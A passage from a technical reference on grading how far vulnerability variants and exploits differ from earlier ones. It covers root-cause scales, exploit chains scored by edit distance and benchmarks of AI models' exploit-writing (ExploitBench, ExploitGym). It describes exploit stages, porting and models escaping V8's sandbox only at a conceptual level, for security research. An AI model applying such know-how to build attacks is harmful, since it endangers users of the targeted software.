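similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries, here 25. The denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths, √27 × √25. The similarity is therefore about 0.96, where 1 means the counts are in identical proportions. Kang and colleagues used the method to find 112 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 273 packages for the Debian operating system.

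A similarity of 0.96 does not mean that the root causes are 96% the same, because the counts leave out the order of the operations and a decisive difference may change only one count. Tracer has a few extra entries for such differences, including one for comparing a value with a fixed limit, a common way to prevent an overflow. If this entry simply added a 1 to the vector, a repaired copy of GIMP's code would score √(27/28), or 0.98, against the original. The repaired code would rank above libXcursor's real vulnerability unless the tool gave the check extra weight. Some mistakes, such as JScript's failure to keep a record of a variable, are also hard to express as data flowing from a file to a sensitive operation.

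### Variants found with language models

When language models search for variants, someone still has to decide what counts as one. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) use a written rule in *One Bug, Hundreds Behind*. They ran the search of the Linux kernel with 135 rules that *The History Is the Detector* describes. Their tool, BugStone, can have a model turn a patch into a rule, for example that programmers must check a certain function's result before using it because the function may fail. BugStone then collects the kernel's calls to that function, has a model judge whether each call breaks the rule, and reports those judged to break it as possible variants.

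The wording of the rule therefore determines how far a variant can be from its seed. Wu and colleagues warn that a very abstract rule produces too many reports, while a very detailed one fits little besides the original code. They want a rule to name the misused code, the action that prevents the bug, the expected damage and the situations where the rule applies. Most of their 135 rules are narrow, and 111 require programmers to check a function's result or clean up after an error.

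Wu and colleagues also tested models on pairs of code from before and after a fix. A pair counted as correct only if the model labeled the old code faulty and the new code sound, so random guessing would score 25%. Meta's Llama 4 scored 17% without guidance, 64% with an example patch and 79% with a rule that described the mistake abstractly. The rule probably helped more because patches contain a lot of irrelevant detail. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less guidance.

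A broken rule is not always a vulnerability. The 246 rule violations that Wu and colleagues confirmed by hand include performance problems as well as memory errors. In one flagged case, a function did not release its memory after an error, but the functions that called it did.

*TyPatch* (2026) uses a language model only to write the rule. The model reads a fix and specifies which object to track, which actions change its state and which state is an error. Conventional program analysis then looks for kernel code that reaches the error state. Starting from 100 old fixes, TyPatch found 559 bugs in Linux 6.16, and developers have confirmed 121 of them. The analysis applies each rule the same way throughout the kernel, but it presumably misses mistakes that are hard to express as a forbidden sequence of states.

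Park and Yun give AI agents much more freedom. Their tool, AFuzz, gives an agent an old bug, and the agent works out the root cause, looks for places where it might recur and writes test programs to check. One of these old bugs, found by Google's AI agent Big Sleep, was in V8's Maglev compiler, where Maglev stored a count in a field too small for it. AFuzz then found the same mistake in Turboshaft, another V8 compiler. The code is different, and the Turboshaft bug is triggered through WebAssembly, a low-level format for web programs, rather than JavaScript.

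AFuzz found 40 bugs in V8, including three duplicates of known bugs, and Park and Yun list each one with the seed that led to it. But AFuzz's final check tests whether the bug is real, not whether it resembles the seed. An agent could stray from the seed, find an unrelated bug and still credit the seed. The list therefore records how AFuzz found each bug, much like Zheng and colleagues' definition of a variant, and a grader would have to compare the root causes separately. The seeds appear to help. With about $1,000 spent at each of three settings, AFuzz found nine bugs with seeds and two without, although these numbers are small.

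AFuzz compares root causes to avoid repeating work. Before an agent tests an idea, the tool looks for earlier ideas about the same file and within 20 lines of the same location. If it finds any, a smaller model decides whether the suspected error is the same. In one case, an agent suggested reaching Turboshaft's undersized field through exception handling, and AFuzz rejected the idea because it was the same error reached by another path. The location filter saves money, but if two descriptions of one error point to different files, the model never compares them.

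### A scale for root-cause distance

The scale below is this reference's own illustration, not an established standard. It ranks the relations between root causes, and the grader chooses the lowest grade that fits. The steps between grades are not equal, so averaging grades would mean little.

| Grade | Relation to the seed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same error, same path | The WebKit flaw that returned after developers undid its fix |
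| 1 | Same error, another path | Postcard's name field, when a card comes from a file and not from the web form |
| 2 | Same mistake, same component | Postcard's greeting field, which also lacks a length check |
| 3 | Same mistake, another component or product | The wrongly calculated image sizes in GIMP and libXcursor |
| 4 | Same broad class only | The use-after-free bugs in JScript and in Postcard's deleted cards |
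| 5 | Unrelated | Postcard's missing length check and its swapped cards |

Graders can ask whether one correction in the right place would have prevented both bugs. If so, the grade is 0 or 1, and they can tell which by checking whether the old trigger still works. If developers would have had to make a similar correction twice, the grade is 2 or 3, depending on what counts as a component. Such a pair of bugs in Maglev and Turboshaft is a 2 if the component is V8 and a 3 if each compiler is its own component, so graders should define component boundaries beforehand. A reasonably specific CWE entry shared by both bugs can support a 4.

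The question does not always have a clear answer. In one of Stone's cases, Apple fixed a buffer overflow in iOS by checking that a size was below a maximum, but did not check it against a minimum. A grader who thinks the error was the lack of a proper range check would say Apple half fixed it, and choose 0 or 1. One who treats the two limits as separate checks would see two similar omissions and choose 2.

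CVE-2021-1732 and CVE-2022-21882 are flaws in win32k, a part of the Windows kernel. Stone reported that Microsoft blocked one route but left the root cause, which fits grade 1. A second grader might argue that the mistake was the lack of a check on each route. That would mean two mistakes of the same kind in one component, which is grade 2. Stone's description fits grade 1 better, and the two graders would differ by only one step.

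The distance between the root causes of CVE-2021-40444 and CVE-2022-30190 (Follina) is more open to disagreement. CVE-2021-40444 is a flaw in MSHTML, the Windows component that displays web pages inside other programs. Follina involves Microsoft's Support Diagnostic Tool, which Word could start through a special type of link. Stone lists Follina as a variant of the MSHTML flaw but does not explain in her overview which error they share.

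One grader might say that, in both cases, Windows let outside content reach a powerful component without enough restrictions. That would be the same mistake in another component, so the grade would be 3. Another grader might look at what each component did wrong with the data it received, find two different errors and choose 4 or 5. A 4 would require a shared class of error narrower than improper input validation, because almost any two vulnerabilities would qualify under that one. Attackers used Office documents to reach both flaws, but this similarity in the attack is weak evidence about the programming errors. Given Stone's judgement, 3 is a reasonable provisional grade, with a range of 3 to 5 until someone identifies the shared error more precisely.

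Both disagreements come from how broadly the grader describes the mistake. Graders should therefore describe the mistake in a sentence before choosing a grade, much as BugStone writes a rule before it searches. If their grades then differ, the sentences will show whether they disagree about the facts or only about how broadly to describe the mistake.

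## How can the distance between two exploits be graded?

A root cause is usually one mistake that an analyst can describe in a sentence, whereas an exploit has several steps, and an attacker can replace one and keep the rest. An analyst can therefore compare two exploits step by step, treating each as a chain in which every step turns one kind of control over the program into another. This takes more work than labeling each exploit, but it shows which parts of an attack were new.

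### Exploits as programs

Dullien (2017), in *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability*, defines an exploit as a program for a machine that nobody meant to build. The machine developers intend to build moves between sensible states. Postcard's intended machine, for example, has a state for every possible collection of cards. The real computer's memory can also hold values that match no such state, and a bug may put them there. The software then applies its normal operations to data that make no sense. Dullien calls the result a *weird machine*. The attacker's inputs are its program, and it carries out each one by changing memory in ways the developers never intended.

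Dullien divides exploitation into setup, instantiation and programming, and demonstrates them on a small server. The server stores passwords, each with a secret, and gives out a secret only to someone who sends its password. The attacker can flip one bit of memory, once. In one version of the server, each entry contains the location of the next. During setup, the attacker adds and removes entries until they lie in a convenient order. Instantiation is the bit flip, which changes one of these locations so that the server reads an entry from the wrong place. Programming consists of ordinary requests, one of which makes the server delete the misread entry. The deletion overwrites the victim's password with a number the attacker can predict. The attacker then sends that number and receives the victim's secret.

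Another version of the server keeps its entries in a plain array. Dullien proves that the bit flip is practically useless there, because an attacker without it could do as well with at most 10,000 more requests, very few compared with about four billion possible passwords. Both versions do the same job, and the attacker has the same bit flip in each. An analyst therefore can't assume that an exploit step from one program will work in another just because the bugs give an attacker the same primitive.

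Dullien also thinks that a single vulnerability probably has infinitely many exploits that reach the same goal by different means. Many of them must differ only trivially, so comparing the powers gained and the methods used is more useful than comparing the exact inputs. An attacker who targets the same program repeatedly is programming closely related machines, and Dullien doubts that defenders can prevent the attacker from finding reusable fragments just by adding randomness. This is a theoretical reason to expect short distances between exploits for the same program.

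### Dividing an exploit into steps

The 2013 survey by Szekeres and colleagues offers a starting point by dividing memory attacks into stages. In the first two, a pointer becomes invalid and the program uses it. In the third, the attacker corrupts or reads some internal data. To run code, the attacker then needs the address of that code (stage four), the program must follow a corrupted pointer to it (stage five), and the code must run (stage six). Other attacks leave this route after the second stage and may overwrite the program's code, leak data, or change a value such as the one that records whether a user is an administrator.

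The model also allows the sequence to repeat. If the attacker corrupts another pointer in the third stage, they can use it to start again from the first, usually with more power. The Postcard exploit does this when it corrupts the address that "view" and "edit" use. A stage number therefore doesn't show how far an exploit has progressed. It doesn't identify the method either, since two attackers can reach stage four by learning the same address in unrelated ways.

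Attack catalogues are coarser still. MITRE's CAPEC, a catalogue of attack patterns, has an entry called "Overflow Buffers". MITRE's ATT&CK, which catalogues what intruders do, has one called "Exploitation for Privilege Escalation". Nearly every Linux exploit discussed so far would fit the ATT&CK entry, whether it used a cross-cache attack or an altered copy of a file. That level of detail is enough to describe an intrusion, but it gives most pairs of kernel exploits a distance of zero. The ladder of milestones in ExploitBench, an AI benchmark, doesn't solve the problem either, because it measures progress towards a full exploit rather than distance from earlier exploits.

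A workable rule is that a step ends when the attacker gains a new power. Google asks kernelCTF researchers for a slightly finer division. For example, they have to describe arranging the heap, leaking information and overwriting kernel memory as separate steps. Under the rule used here, arranging the heap is part of the step it prepares for, because it gives the attacker no new power by itself. Google also wants researchers to name the kernel objects involved in each step and their roles, which makes it much easier to tell whether two exploits use the same method.

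The two exploit chains must also end at the same point to be comparable. Szekeres and colleagues count an attack on a program's control flow as successful once the attacker's code starts to run, and they leave out permissions and sandboxes. A chain that stops there will look shorter than one that also escapes a sandbox.

### What the bug allows

The first primitive in a chain can be hard to establish because a crash shows only one thing the bug can do. *GREBE* (Lin et al., 2022) studied 60 previously reported Linux kernel bugs, using a fuzzer that concentrates on the faulty code and varies the circumstances in which the kernel reaches it. On average, the fuzzer produced at least two further kinds of error per bug. For 26 of the bugs, the new errors suggested that attackers could do more than the original report indicated.

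Discovering that a bug is more exploitable than it seemed can change how people treat it. Lin (2023), in *Towards Understanding and Reducing Exploitability of Linux Kernel Bugs*, describes CVE-2021-3715, which was in Linux for over six years. Developers fixed it without much attention because it seemed minor, and Linux distributions left it unpatched for another year, until further work showed that it could cause an exploitable use-after-free. The known first step of a possible attack had changed, although the root cause was the same. An analyst should therefore record the primitive an exploit uses rather than the label on the first crash report.

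A promising primitive may still not produce a working exploit on a particular system. Zou, Hao and colleagues note in *SyzBridge* that automatic assessment tools rate hundreds of Linux bugs as high-risk, yet only a tiny fraction of the bugs found by fuzzing have become exploits for distributions such as Ubuntu and Fedora. The tools test only the main version of the kernel, not the modified versions that distributions ship.

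Other tools start from a trigger and try to build the rest of the chain. According to *AEM* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), they mostly follow templates from past attacks, so they are better suited to applying known techniques than to finding new ones. Jiang and colleagues gave one of them, KOOBE, three existing out-of-bounds access exploits to use as triggers. KOOBE produced no working exploit because it failed at its first task, determining what that access allowed. Three cases chosen by the developers of a competing method are too few to judge KOOBE by, but they show that an attempt to exploit a bug can fail before reaching any step that needs a new technique, even when the bug already has a known exploit.

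### Moving an exploit to another version

Attempts to move an exploit between versions of the same program come closest to measuring exploitation distance. Because the bug stays the same, any change is to the attack.

Jiang and colleagues collected 78 Linux exploits and found that about 80% were designed for only one version of the kernel. They got 28 of them working and ran each on other kernels with the same vulnerability, which gave 182 combinations of exploit and kernel. The exploit worked unchanged in 92 combinations. In another 67, it failed and needed adjustment, but its strategy was still usable. The remaining 23, about one in eight, needed a new strategy.

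On Linux 4.1, an exploit for CVE-2017-11176 replaces a freed object with data chosen by the attacker. On Linux 4.4, a field in that object has moved, and another field must be zero or the kernel waits forever. Adjusting the exploit means changing both values but keeping the method. AEM, the tool built by Jiang and colleagues, finds such changes by comparing how the exploit runs on the two kernels. It made 56 of the 67 adjustments. The data layout had changed in 53 of these cases and the code in 10; both had changed in seven. The other 11 adjustments failed because AEM could not run kernels with the processor settings those exploits needed.

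The 23 combinations that needed a new strategy were less alike. Ten failed because the kernel managed memory differently. In one example, the object that the attacker used to fill the freed space no longer came from the same cache. Jiang and colleagues point out that another object might work, so a familiar technique may be enough. In six combinations, the kernel's configuration blocked the attack, for instance by making a pointer read-only. Five lacked a data structure that the exploit relied on, and two lacked a kernel feature. The study therefore counts a strategy as new if the old one would not work, even if the replacement is a known technique.

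The time it takes to move an exploit is a poor measure of distance. AEM moved ten of the exploits in between 39 minutes and just over six hours each, but took almost 90 hours to move another, which needed three adjustments to its data. AEM spent most of the time tracing the kernel's execution, which is slow and has little to do with how new an attack is.

The proportions may not apply to current exploits. The kernels ranged from version 4.1 to 4.16, some exploits appear in many more combinations than others, and AEM moves an exploit only as far as its main primitive. Later steps, such as bypassing a mitigation, could need more new work. Every exploit in the study also still triggered its bug on every affected kernel, which may not be true in other comparisons. *ReproShift* (2026) describes a tool for cases where the trigger fails because interfaces, settings or paths through the kernel have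 changed. An analyst should record such repairs separately, since their immediate result is a crash rather than a new capability for the attacker.

### A scale for exploit steps

The scale below, like the one for root causes, is this reference's own illustration and not an established standard. The grader compares each step with a named set of exploits and techniques and chooses the lowest grade that fits.

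| Grade | Relation to the reference set | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reused unchanged | Postcard's "view" command still reads from whatever address is in the record |
| 1 | Re-tuned: same method, different values, sizes or timing | The exploit for CVE-2017-11176 on Linux 4.4 |
| 2 | Known technique, new to this target | The first heap spray against Postcard |
| 3 | No precedent in the set | The first way to turn a wrong picture size in Postcard into control of a record |

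Grade 3 means "no public precedent" only if the set includes all public techniques.

A grader can separate grades 0 and 1 from the others by asking whether the attacker needed a different method or only different facts about the target. Google's draft *kernelCTF exploit submission style guide* makes such facts easier to see. Under the guide, researchers should name any value that depends on the target or needs fine-tuning, and preferably keep target-related details together at the top of the code. If two exploits follow the guide and differ only in those values, their steps are probably all grade 0 or 1.

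Replacing a kernel object can be harder to grade. If an attacker fills freed memory with a different kind of object but uses it in the same way, a grade of 1 seems reasonable. A 2 might fit if the new object gives the attacker control by another known method. If nobody has described that use of the object, a 3 is possible, and kernelCTF might pay its bonus for a new technique. Graders should therefore record which object each exploit uses and what it does there before choosing a number.

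### A distance between two chains

An *edit distance* is the lowest total score for turning one sequence into another by keeping, changing, adding and dropping items. Spelling checkers use it to compare words. For exploits, the items are steps. A scale could score a reused step 0, a re-tuned or dropped step 1, a known technique new to the target 3 and a step without precedent 9. An added step would score at least 1, even if it is familiar, because the attacker has to fit it into the chain.

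Let D(i, j) be the lowest cost of turning the first i steps of the old exploit into the first j steps of the new one. D(0, 0) is 0, and the other values follow from

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + c(j), D(i−1, j−1) + s(i, j) }

leaving out any option with a negative index. The first option drops old step i, the second adds new step j at cost c(j), and the third turns one into the other at cost s(i, j). This last cost is 0 if the steps are the same and 1 if the attacker only re-tuned the old one. Otherwise it equals c(j), which is 1, 3 or 9 depending on how familiar the new step is. The distance is the value of D when i and j cover both chains.

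Two invented exploits for later releases of Postcard show how this works. The reference set contains the original Postcard exploit and all public techniques.

The "deletion exploit" uses the bug in which Postcard keeps a pointer to a deleted card. The developers have also rearranged the records, limited the stored length and restricted where code pointers can lead. The attacker fills the freed memory with the text of a new card, adapts the second step to the new record, and replaces the last two steps with known techniques from other programs. The "picture exploit" starts with an overflow from the greeting field, which now reaches only the picture size. The attacker finds a previously unknown way to use the wrong size to control a record, then uses the rest of the old exploit.

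| Power gained | Deletion exploit | Cost | Picture exploit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a picture size | Not needed | – | Old overflow, re-tuned | 1 |
| Control of a record | Known technique, new to Postcard | 3 | No precedent | 9 |
| Reading and writing at any address | Re-tuned | 1 | Unchanged | 0 |
| Knowledge of the memory layout | Known technique, new to Postcard | 3 | Unchanged | 0 |
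| Running chosen code | Known technique, new to Postcard | 3 | Unchanged | 0 |
| Total | | 10 | | 10 |

For the picture exploit, replacing the old overflow with the new one adds 1 to the distance, inserting the unprecedented step adds 9, and the other three steps add nothing. No other alignment gives a smaller distance for either exploit.

Both exploits total 10, but the deletion exploit's grades are 2, 1, 2, 2 and the picture exploit's are 1, 3, 0, 0, 0. The deletion exploit required an attacker who knew many existing methods and could combine them, while the picture exploit required one new idea and could copy almost everything else. Defenders would also respond differently. A single new defence against the picture exploit's unprecedented step might stop it, whereas the deletion exploit consists of techniques they already know.

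The tie also depends on the points assigned to each grade. If a step without precedent counted for 5 points, the picture exploit would score 6 and look much closer to the original than the deletion exploit. If it counted for 20, the picture exploit would score 21. The evidence so far doesn't establish the right ratio. The total also changes with how the analyst divides an exploit into steps. An analyst who splits the first step of the deletion exploit into freeing the record and refilling it could count two known techniques and get 13. Anyone who publishes a total should therefore publish the list of steps and grades beside it.

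### Choosing the reference set

A grader can choose from three natural reference sets: the seed's exploit, all public exploits for the same target, or all public techniques for any target. Suppose somebody has already published another Postcard exploit, for a different bug, which also refills the memory of a deleted card. The deletion exploit then receives these grades:

| Reference set | Grades | Total |
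|---|---|---|
| The seed's exploit | 3, 1, 3, 3 | 28 |
| All public exploits for Postcard | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 20 |
| All public techniques | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 8 |

The exploit is the same in each row. Adding precedents to the set can lower a grade but not raise it, so a small set makes an attack look newer.

Each set suits a different question. Comparing with the seed's exploit shows how much of that attack survived a patch or version change. Comparing with the exploits for one target shows whether its defenders have seen a step before. Only the set of all public techniques can support a claim that a method is new, and it has to include attacks on very different software. A commentary in Communications of the ACM observes that the most effective techniques used the attacked systems' own abstractions, which made them portable to seemingly unrelated implementations. The set also needs a cut-off date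 before the attacker began work, because a new method can look like a copy if the grader includes methods that became public later.

The lack of a public exploit does not show that an attack needs a new technique. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the published exploit did not work on the kernel in question in 90 combinations, so somebody looking only for a working exploit might have found none. The existing strategy was still good enough in 67 of the 90. A public exploit may be missing simply because nobody has had a reason to write one or because its author has kept it private. To claim a new technique, a grader has to identify the new step and search for precedents for that step, including in exploits for other bugs.

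### Attacks with only one step

Exploits for many web application flaws offer little to compare. In an SQL injection, for example, an application passes part of a visitor's input to its database as a command. A single request may both trigger the flaw and return the private data the attacker wants. The attacker has no weak primitives to strengthen and often no memory defences to bypass.

In *CrossPloit*, Nguyen-Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested how much variation remains by trying working attacks on Python web software against older versions that vulnerability databases did not list as affected. They confirmed that 149 of these versions were vulnerable. The original attack worked unchanged on only 22 of them and had to be adapted for the other 127, so some exploitation distance remains.

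Most of the adaptations were small, however. In 58 cases, the attack had to use a different function or entry point, often because the old one had moved or been renamed. In 41, the input needed a different size, encoding or character set. Twenty-two required changes to the software environment, and 17 to the configuration. Some cases belong to several groups. Environment changes may not count as exploitation work, since researchers have to rebuild an old system for a test, whereas a real victim is already running one. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues also rejected any adaptation that changed the type of vulnerability or the primitive. Most of these attacks would therefore receive a grade of 0 or 1.

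The difficult group contains 29 cases in which the attack had to reach the same flaw by another route. One involves Django, a framework for building websites. Its function for turning web addresses in a text into links becomes extremely slow on certain text. The published attack did nothing to Django 4.0, which lacked the code the attack relied on, but different punctuation slowed down the same function. The official patch also fixed this slowdown when the researchers applied it to the old version. This case gets a grade of 1 on the root-cause scale, for the same error reached by another path. If a grader also counted the new route as a new exploitation technique, one change would increase both distances.

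These cases were hard despite their low exploitation distance. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues tested 18 combinations of AI models and agent software, and none solved more than 37.9% of the cases that needed another route. The best result for changed functions and entry points was 84.5%. The groups overlap and each combination had only one attempt per case, so the gap can't be attributed to the route alone. But it is large enough to suggest that finding another path to a known error can be hard even when the attack has only one step.

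Some web attacks take several steps. For example, a flaw that reveals one file might expose a password, which opens an administration page where the attacker can run code. An analyst can grade these steps like those of a memory attack. When an attack has only one step, the analyst should report the number of steps with the grade, because with the values used above, a total of 3 could describe either a one-step web attack that used a technique new to the application or a five-step kernel exploit in which the attacker re-tuned three steps and reused two.

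## How much new exploitation can AI models do when the bug is given?

When a test gives an AI model the bug, the root-cause distance is zero, so the results depend on whether the model can trigger the bug and turn the trigger into an exploit. Three experiments from the first half of 2026 tested models this way. The strongest model turned nearly half of the bugs in a hard browser test into complete exploits. In another test, it repeated more than a quarter of its successes after researchers switched on common defences. The methods researchers identified were mostly new combinations of known ones, although at least one exploit probably went beyond anything published.

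### From a patch to an exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave nine AI models 41 known V8 bugs. For each bug, a model received a short description, the patch, the vulnerable source code and tools for building and debugging it, but no trigger. An attacker is in much the same position after a vendor publishes a fix. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls a patch "a roadmap to the bug" because comparing the code before and after shows what changed.

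Lee and Brumley divide the work into 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers. Tier 5 is the easiest.

| Tier | What the model has to demonstrate | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its input reaches the patched function and the patched lines | 2 |
| 4 | Its input triggers the bug, for example by crashing only the vulnerable version | 3 |
| 3 | It controls objects and memory inside the V8 sandbox | 4 |
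| 2 | It can find out the memory layout and read and write outside the sandbox | 5 |
| 1 | It controls where the program continues, and runs code of its choice | 2 |

A program grades every capability, without human or AI judges. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader hides a random number at some address, has the exploit read that address and checks the result. It repeats the test three times with different memory layouts and gives credit only if the exploit succeeds every time. This rule undercounts exploits that work only some of the time.

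Each model had three runs per bug, of up to 300 turns each. A turn is one round of thinking and one use of a tool. V8's normal defences, including the sandbox, were on. For each tier, the table shows the number of bugs for which a model gained at least one capability in any of its three runs. The last two columns show code execution and average cost.

| Model | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Ran chosen code | Cost per run |
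|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $204 |
| GPT-5.5 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $1 |

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, was the only model that regularly escaped the sandbox. Four of the eight public models often gained control inside it but almost never outside, and the other four rarely did more than trigger the bug. All nine reached the patched code for at least 38 bugs, as expected, since they had the patch. Many patches also include a test that partly triggers the bug.

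Lee and Brumley argue that the public models did not fail for lack of turns. The failed runs ended after very different numbers of turns instead of clustering at the turn limit, and Mythos Preview succeeded within the same limit. Lee and Brumley also write that each step takes about ten times as many turns as the one before, but their figures don't support that. In its successful runs, Mythos Preview had its first primitives by about turn 40, could read and write inside the sandbox by turn 60, and ran its own code between turns 110 and 200.

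A run may also end early because the model gave up. Lee and Brumley tested this by repeating the experiment with coaching, in which the software told models to continue if they stopped early and to submit partial work. GPT-5.5 then reached tier 3 on 22 bugs instead of 13, but it reached tier 2 on only one. Giving up early therefore seems to explain some of its failures inside the sandbox but not its failure to get out. Coaching did not help every model. Gemini's tier 3 count fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended with technical errors, and Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 bugs instead of 18.

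GPT-5.5 completed one exploit, for CVE-2024-2887, when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's agent software. The successful run cost $17.80. Without Codex, the model had already gained every capability except code execution on the same bug, so Codex helped it with the last step. Mythos Preview exploited this bug in all three of its runs.

Bugcrowd, a security company with which Brumley is affiliated, gave higher figures for GPT-5.5 than the paper does in a blog post announcing the benchmark. The post says GPT-5.5 bypassed the sandbox about half the time and achieved code execution on two vulnerabilities. In the paper, it got out of the sandbox on at most two of the 41 bugs and achieved code execution on one. The "half the time" figure may mistakenly refer to tier 3, which is still inside the sandbox. GPT-5.5 reached that tier on 20 bugs with Codex and 22 with coaching.

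The figure of two vulnerabilities matches the public leaderboard as of 22 May 2026, a week after the paper's date, though the leaderboard may use different runs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, also reports this figure. The Decoder puts the cost of 123 Codex runs at about $3,075, or $25 each, whereas the paper gives an average of $10. The paper is the safer source because it gives the counts for each tier and setting.

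Cheng and colleagues also give a higher figure for Mythos Preview, 21 bugs, because they combine the runs with and without coaching, which gives each bug six attempts instead of three. They write that Anthropic ran all the Claude models and sent the results and transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. But Lee and Brumley write that they conducted every experiment themselves and that Anthropic only provided credits. If Anthropic's account is right, the results for its own models are less independent than Lee and Brumley's paper suggests, although the automatic grading leaves little room for favourable judgements.

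Results for newer models are scarce and hard to interpret. LLM Stats, an undated leaderboard, lists a self-reported score of 0.780 for Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, and describes the score as the share of challenges solved. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark's own leaderboard reports the average share of the 16 capabilities gained. If the 0.780 is that average, Fable 5 gained an average of about 12.5 capabilities per run, which would be a strong result but wouldn't show how many bugs the model fully exploited.

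### The type of bug

The public models got furthest with type confusions in V8's WebAssembly code. Lee and Brumley point out that the relevant code is compact and that the path from such a bug to a first primitive is short and documented. These bugs therefore need little new exploitation work. The public models gained no primitives from bugs in the just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which translate a page's script into machine code as the page runs. Exploiting these bugs requires a model to work out how several rounds of optimisation affect each other and when V8 compiles a given function.

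JIT bugs also rarely cause crashes, because the compiler produces wrong instructions without itself corrupting memory. The tests in tier 4 often miss such errors, and without a crash, a model has less evidence that its input triggered the bug. This may partly explain the low scores for these bugs, apart from how hard they are to exploit.

Lee and Brumley conclude that the type of bug matters much less once a model can reliably build general primitives. Mythos Preview's 18 successes include six WebAssembly type confusions, three bugs in what they call the JIT-compiler family, and nine from a "historical baseline cohort".

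These results are weak evidence that Mythos Preview found all types of bug equally easy to exploit. Half of the successes are in a group that isn't a type of bug, and the success counts mean little without the number of bugs of each type. The three bugs in the JIT family apparently come from Maglev, Ignition and a feature called explicit resource management. Maglev is a JIT compiler, but Ignition is V8's interpreter. The results do show that Mythos Preview could exploit bugs outside WebAssembly, the group on which the public models did best.

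### The same bug with more defences

Wang and colleagues used almost the opposite set-up in ExploitGym. By default, they gave the model a trigger and a description but withheld the patch. Of the 898 tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, such as the media converter FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 come from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel. Each model had one attempt per task and two hours to complete it. An attempt counts as a success only if the model exploited the bug it was given. The models also broke in through other bugs, but those cases are less informative about exploitation alone.

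Wang and colleagues first ran every task with the main defences off. They then switched the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. The defences were address randomisation for all targets, plus stack canaries for ordinary programs, the sandbox for V8, and limits on user namespaces for Linux. User namespaces are a feature that lets ordinary users reach more of the kernel. In each cell below, the first number is without these defences and the second is with them.

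| Model | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 15 → 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 7 → 0 |
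| GLM-5.1 | 4 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 4 → 0 |

Wang and colleagues report that models still succeeded on 37 ordinary programs, 20 V8 tasks and 12 kernel tasks. These totals are column sums, so a task that two models solved appears to count twice, and the number of distinct tasks may be lower.

The second run is a closer measure of extra exploitation work than a simple success rate, because the model had already exploited the same bug. Mythos Preview repeated 29% of its successes, GPT-5.5 18% and GPT-5.4 6%. The other four models repeated none of their 38 successes. Mythos Preview had about 1.3 times as many successes as GPT-5.5 without the defences and about 2.1 times as many with them, but GPT-5.5 was ahead on the kernel in both conditions.

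Some of the decline is probably chance. Each model had only one attempt, and it might have failed on a second attempt even without the defences. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 18 bugs to run its own code, but it typically succeeded in only two of three runs per bug. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic gave Claude about 350 chances to exploit CVE-2026-2796, a compilation error in a JavaScript engine. A single attempt with the defences on can miss exploits that a model would find if it tried again.

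A failure in the kernel results may not be due to a missing exploitation technique. If a bug is in code that a user can reach only through user namespaces, restricting those namespaces removes the attacker's access to the bug, and more work on the rest of the exploit wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues also switched the defences on together, so the totals don't show which one stopped an exploit.

Even without the defences, many failures have little to do with exploitation skill. Opus 4.7 and Gemini often stopped early because they judged a bug impossible to exploit. They may sometimes have been right, since Wang and colleagues don't know which bugs are exploitable. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons and GLM refused 23, although the companies' external safety filters were off. The time limit also mattered. With six hours allowed, Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after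 the second hour, while Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress in the first 30 minutes.

With the sandbox on, Mythos Preview exploited 17 of ExploitGym's 185 V8 bugs (9%), compared with 18 of 41 (44%) in ExploitBench. Much of this difference probably comes from the choice of bugs. Cheng and colleagues say ExploitBench's bugs come from the V8 Exploit Tracker, which suggests somebody had already judged them worth exploiting. Many of ExploitGym's come from automated fuzzing, which often finds shallow crashes. ExploitBench also supplied the patch and allowed three runs. Neither percentage is therefore a good estimate of how many V8 bugs a model could exploit in general.

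Heelan (2026), in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, tested AI agents on one bug, a zero-day in a small JavaScript engine called QuickJS. An AI agent built by Heelan had found the bug. Agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to exploit it in six scenarios with different defences, restrictions and goals, such as opening a command line or writing a file. Each had ten runs with a limit of 30 million tokens, the units of text that a model processes. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. Together they produced more than 40 different exploits.

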